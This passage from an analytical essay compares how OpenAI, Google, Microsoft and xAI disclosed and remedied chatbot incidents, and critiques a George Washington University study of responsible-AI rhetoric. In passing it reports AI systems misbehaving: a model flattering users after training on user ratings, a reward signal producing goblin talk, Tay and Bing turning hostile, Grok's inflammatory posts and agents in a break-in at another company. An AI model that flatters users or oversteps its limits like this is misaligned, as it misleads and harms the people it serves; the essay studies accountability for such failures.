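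System cards can't show whether behavior problems now stop launches, because companies publish them only for models they release. If OpenAI's testers rejected a candidate model for flattering users, no card for it would appear. The best evidence would be a record of rejected candidates and the reasons, perhaps open to an outside auditor. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 despite knowing about the goblin quirk, but few people would want it to delay a model over something so minor.

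OpenAI did deliver the choice of personalities it had offered in its first statement, although this remedy had little to do with the flattery. The reward signal for one of them, Nerdy, then trained the models to talk about goblins, which was a new but harmless problem.

### Google's launch reforms

Raghavan promised extensive testing before Gemini generated images of people again, but wrote that he couldn't promise there would be no more embarrassing results. Pichai's memo to staff promised wider reforms, including red-teaming.

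Google kept Gemini from generating pictures of people for about six months. In August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that the feature would return with a new image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and only in English. Google mentioned improved test sets and red-teaming, and it ruled out pictures of minors and photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. A company that cared only about headlines could have restored the feature much sooner. The limited return also gave Google time to catch mistakes before most users saw them. But the announcement included no test results, so outsiders couldn't tell how often Gemini still got historical pictures wrong.

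The organizational reforms are harder to assess. In *Building for our AI future*, from April 2024, Pichai told employees that Google was moving some responsible AI teams closer to the people who build its models and others into a central safety team. He also wrote that Google was standardizing the requirements for launching AI features and spending more on red-teaming. These changes fit the February memo well, but this is Google's own account, and Pichai described the work on launch requirements as unfinished.

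When Pichai promised structural changes after Google had released something too soon, 9to5Google wondered whether they would slow launches to leave more time for checking. But Pichai introduced the changes in his April note as a way to work "better and faster". When Google later moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, it gave faster deployment of new models as one reason. Much of what followed Pichai's promise was therefore a reorganization to speed up releases, though speed and safety needn't conflict if the testers sit next to the engineers.

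The reforms had an early test the month after Pichai's April note, when AI Overviews recommended putting glue on pizza. The launch requirements may not have been ready by then, and Search had its own teams and procedures, so this one launch doesn't show that the reforms failed, though it's poor evidence that they had worked.

### What Microsoft changed after Tay

Kevin Scott said in 2023 that Microsoft had needed to solve the problems Tay exposed. There is less public evidence for Microsoft's remedies than for the other three companies', and most of it has to come from comparing the two products.

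Microsoft released the new Bing more carefully than Tay, with two changes that would have helped the earlier chatbot. It tried out Bing's chatbot in a limited preview, whereas it had opened Tay to the public from the start. Bing's trouble also developed, by Microsoft's account, inside individual long conversations, which limited how many people one hostile user could affect. Tay's worst remarks went out on a public Twitter feed, where strangers could build on them.

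Like Tay, Microsoft's later chatbot could pick up hostility from the people it talked to. The technology was very different, so this doesn't show that Microsoft had ignored the lesson of Tay. But Microsoft had described the Tay problem as an attack, and a team preparing for attackers might not think to test an ordinary conversation about when a film is showing. The lesson might have carried over better if Lee had focused more on how Tay responded to people and less on what those people wanted.

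That's speculative, because Microsoft may well have tested for such conversations and missed the problem. Scott didn't say in that remark which problems the company solved or how.

### Words about responsibility

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), two researchers at George Washington University, compared what chatbot developers say about responsible AI with what they do. Their study, *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, covered OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but not Microsoft. The researchers read the companies' websites and technical documents, and asked each chatbot a standard set of questions about how its developer had trained it.

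They found that none of the four companies named anyone on its website, among its staff, managers or board, who was accountable for responsible AI. They searched again in December 2025 and still found no such contact. This fits the incident statements, in which the companies rarely disclosed who had approved anything. It also makes Google's reforms look less complete, because Pichai had written in April 2024 that his changes would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". Google may have made this clear internally, but twenty months later a user with a complaint still couldn't find out from its website who was responsible.

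In the second search, five months after the MechaHitler incident, the researchers also found no policy on self-harm or hate speech for Grok, though they found policies on both for the other three chatbots.

Other parts of the study are weaker. The researchers counted words such as "responsible" and "fair" in technical documents from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and reported that they made up only 0.004 percent of the text. The correct figure is 0.4 percent (391 of 97,854 words), a hundred times as much. The university's press release, *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (George Washington University, 2025), repeats the mistake. Even the correct figure doesn't mean much, because a technical report can describe good safety work without using these words. The count for "accountability" also includes "account", which has several unrelated meanings.

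The chatbots' answers are even weaker evidence. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that chatbots produce plausible text and aren't built to provide verified information about themselves. GPT-4o told them that OpenAI trains on users' conversations only if they opt in, while GPT-5 told them that users have to opt out, so such answers can't establish what a company does. The researchers also noticed that older models tended to describe users' welfare as a duty of AI systems, while newer ones assigned the duty to developers and others. GPT-5 put it on "the humans and organizations that design, deploy, and regulate AI", and Grok 4 included users among those who share it. The newer answers are closer to what most philosophers would say, but users still can't learn from them whom to contact.

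The published version, *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?* (Moreno and Aaronson, 2025), claims in its abstract that there are "significant gaps between corporate rhetoric and practice", but most of its evidence concerns rhetoric. Rhetoric also doesn't predict candor very well. xAI published its chatbot's prompts and Google didn't, even though xAI wrote less about responsible AI.

### How fair the comparison is

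The incidents differ enormously in severity, from a tasteless travel article to sexualized pictures of children and a break-in at another company. More serious incidents might lead to more disclosure, but they also carry more legal risk, so a company with worse failures may look less candid than its competitors even if its managers are equally honest. OpenAI could be very open about goblins because the legal risk was small, whereas it wrote its court filing in *Raine v. OpenAI* to defend itself in a wrongful death case. It would be misleading to compare that filing with a blog post as if OpenAI had written both for the same purpose.

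Some of the companies have also been examined more closely than others. The *New York Times* interviewed dozens of OpenAI employees, and outside investigators examined its agents' transcripts. Nobody has published anything similar about Microsoft's Ottawa article. Some of OpenAI's omissions are on record because people looked for them, and Microsoft may have left out just as much. Grok is also at a disadvantage because it posts in public, where thousands of people can see a bad reply within minutes, while most of ChatGPT's bad replies appear in private conversations.

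Detailed statements are also easier to criticize. OpenAI's account of the thumbs ratings and xAI's printed instructions were specific enough for outsiders to find gaps in them, which nobody can do with "human error". Judging companies only by how many contradictions critics had found would reward the vaguest ones. Asking whether outsiders can check the stated cause partly corrects for this, because a vague statement fails that test.

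Standards have also changed. Microsoft wrote about Tay in 2016, when hardly anyone had published an account of a chatbot's failure. OpenAI wrote nine years later and could learn from the mistakes other companies had made since then.

These differences matter least when two cases are alike. xAI blamed an unapproved prompt edit in both February and May 2025, but it confirmed the edit's wording only in February. The May posts were more inflammatory, which might explain some extra caution, but the two cases are otherwise similar. The cases of OpenAI's flattering model and Google's pictures are also fairly similar. Both companies adjusted a product to please its users, withdrew it amid public ridicule and explained themselves within about a week. OpenAI disclosed that it had launched its model despite its testers' doubts, while Google never publicly explained what its testers had found.

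An overall ranking is much less certain, because it depends on which incidents we count. Microsoft does well judged on Tay alone but badly on the Ottawa incident alone. xAI would rank higher if we ignored everything after July 2025, and OpenAI would rank lower if it had not published its second statements.
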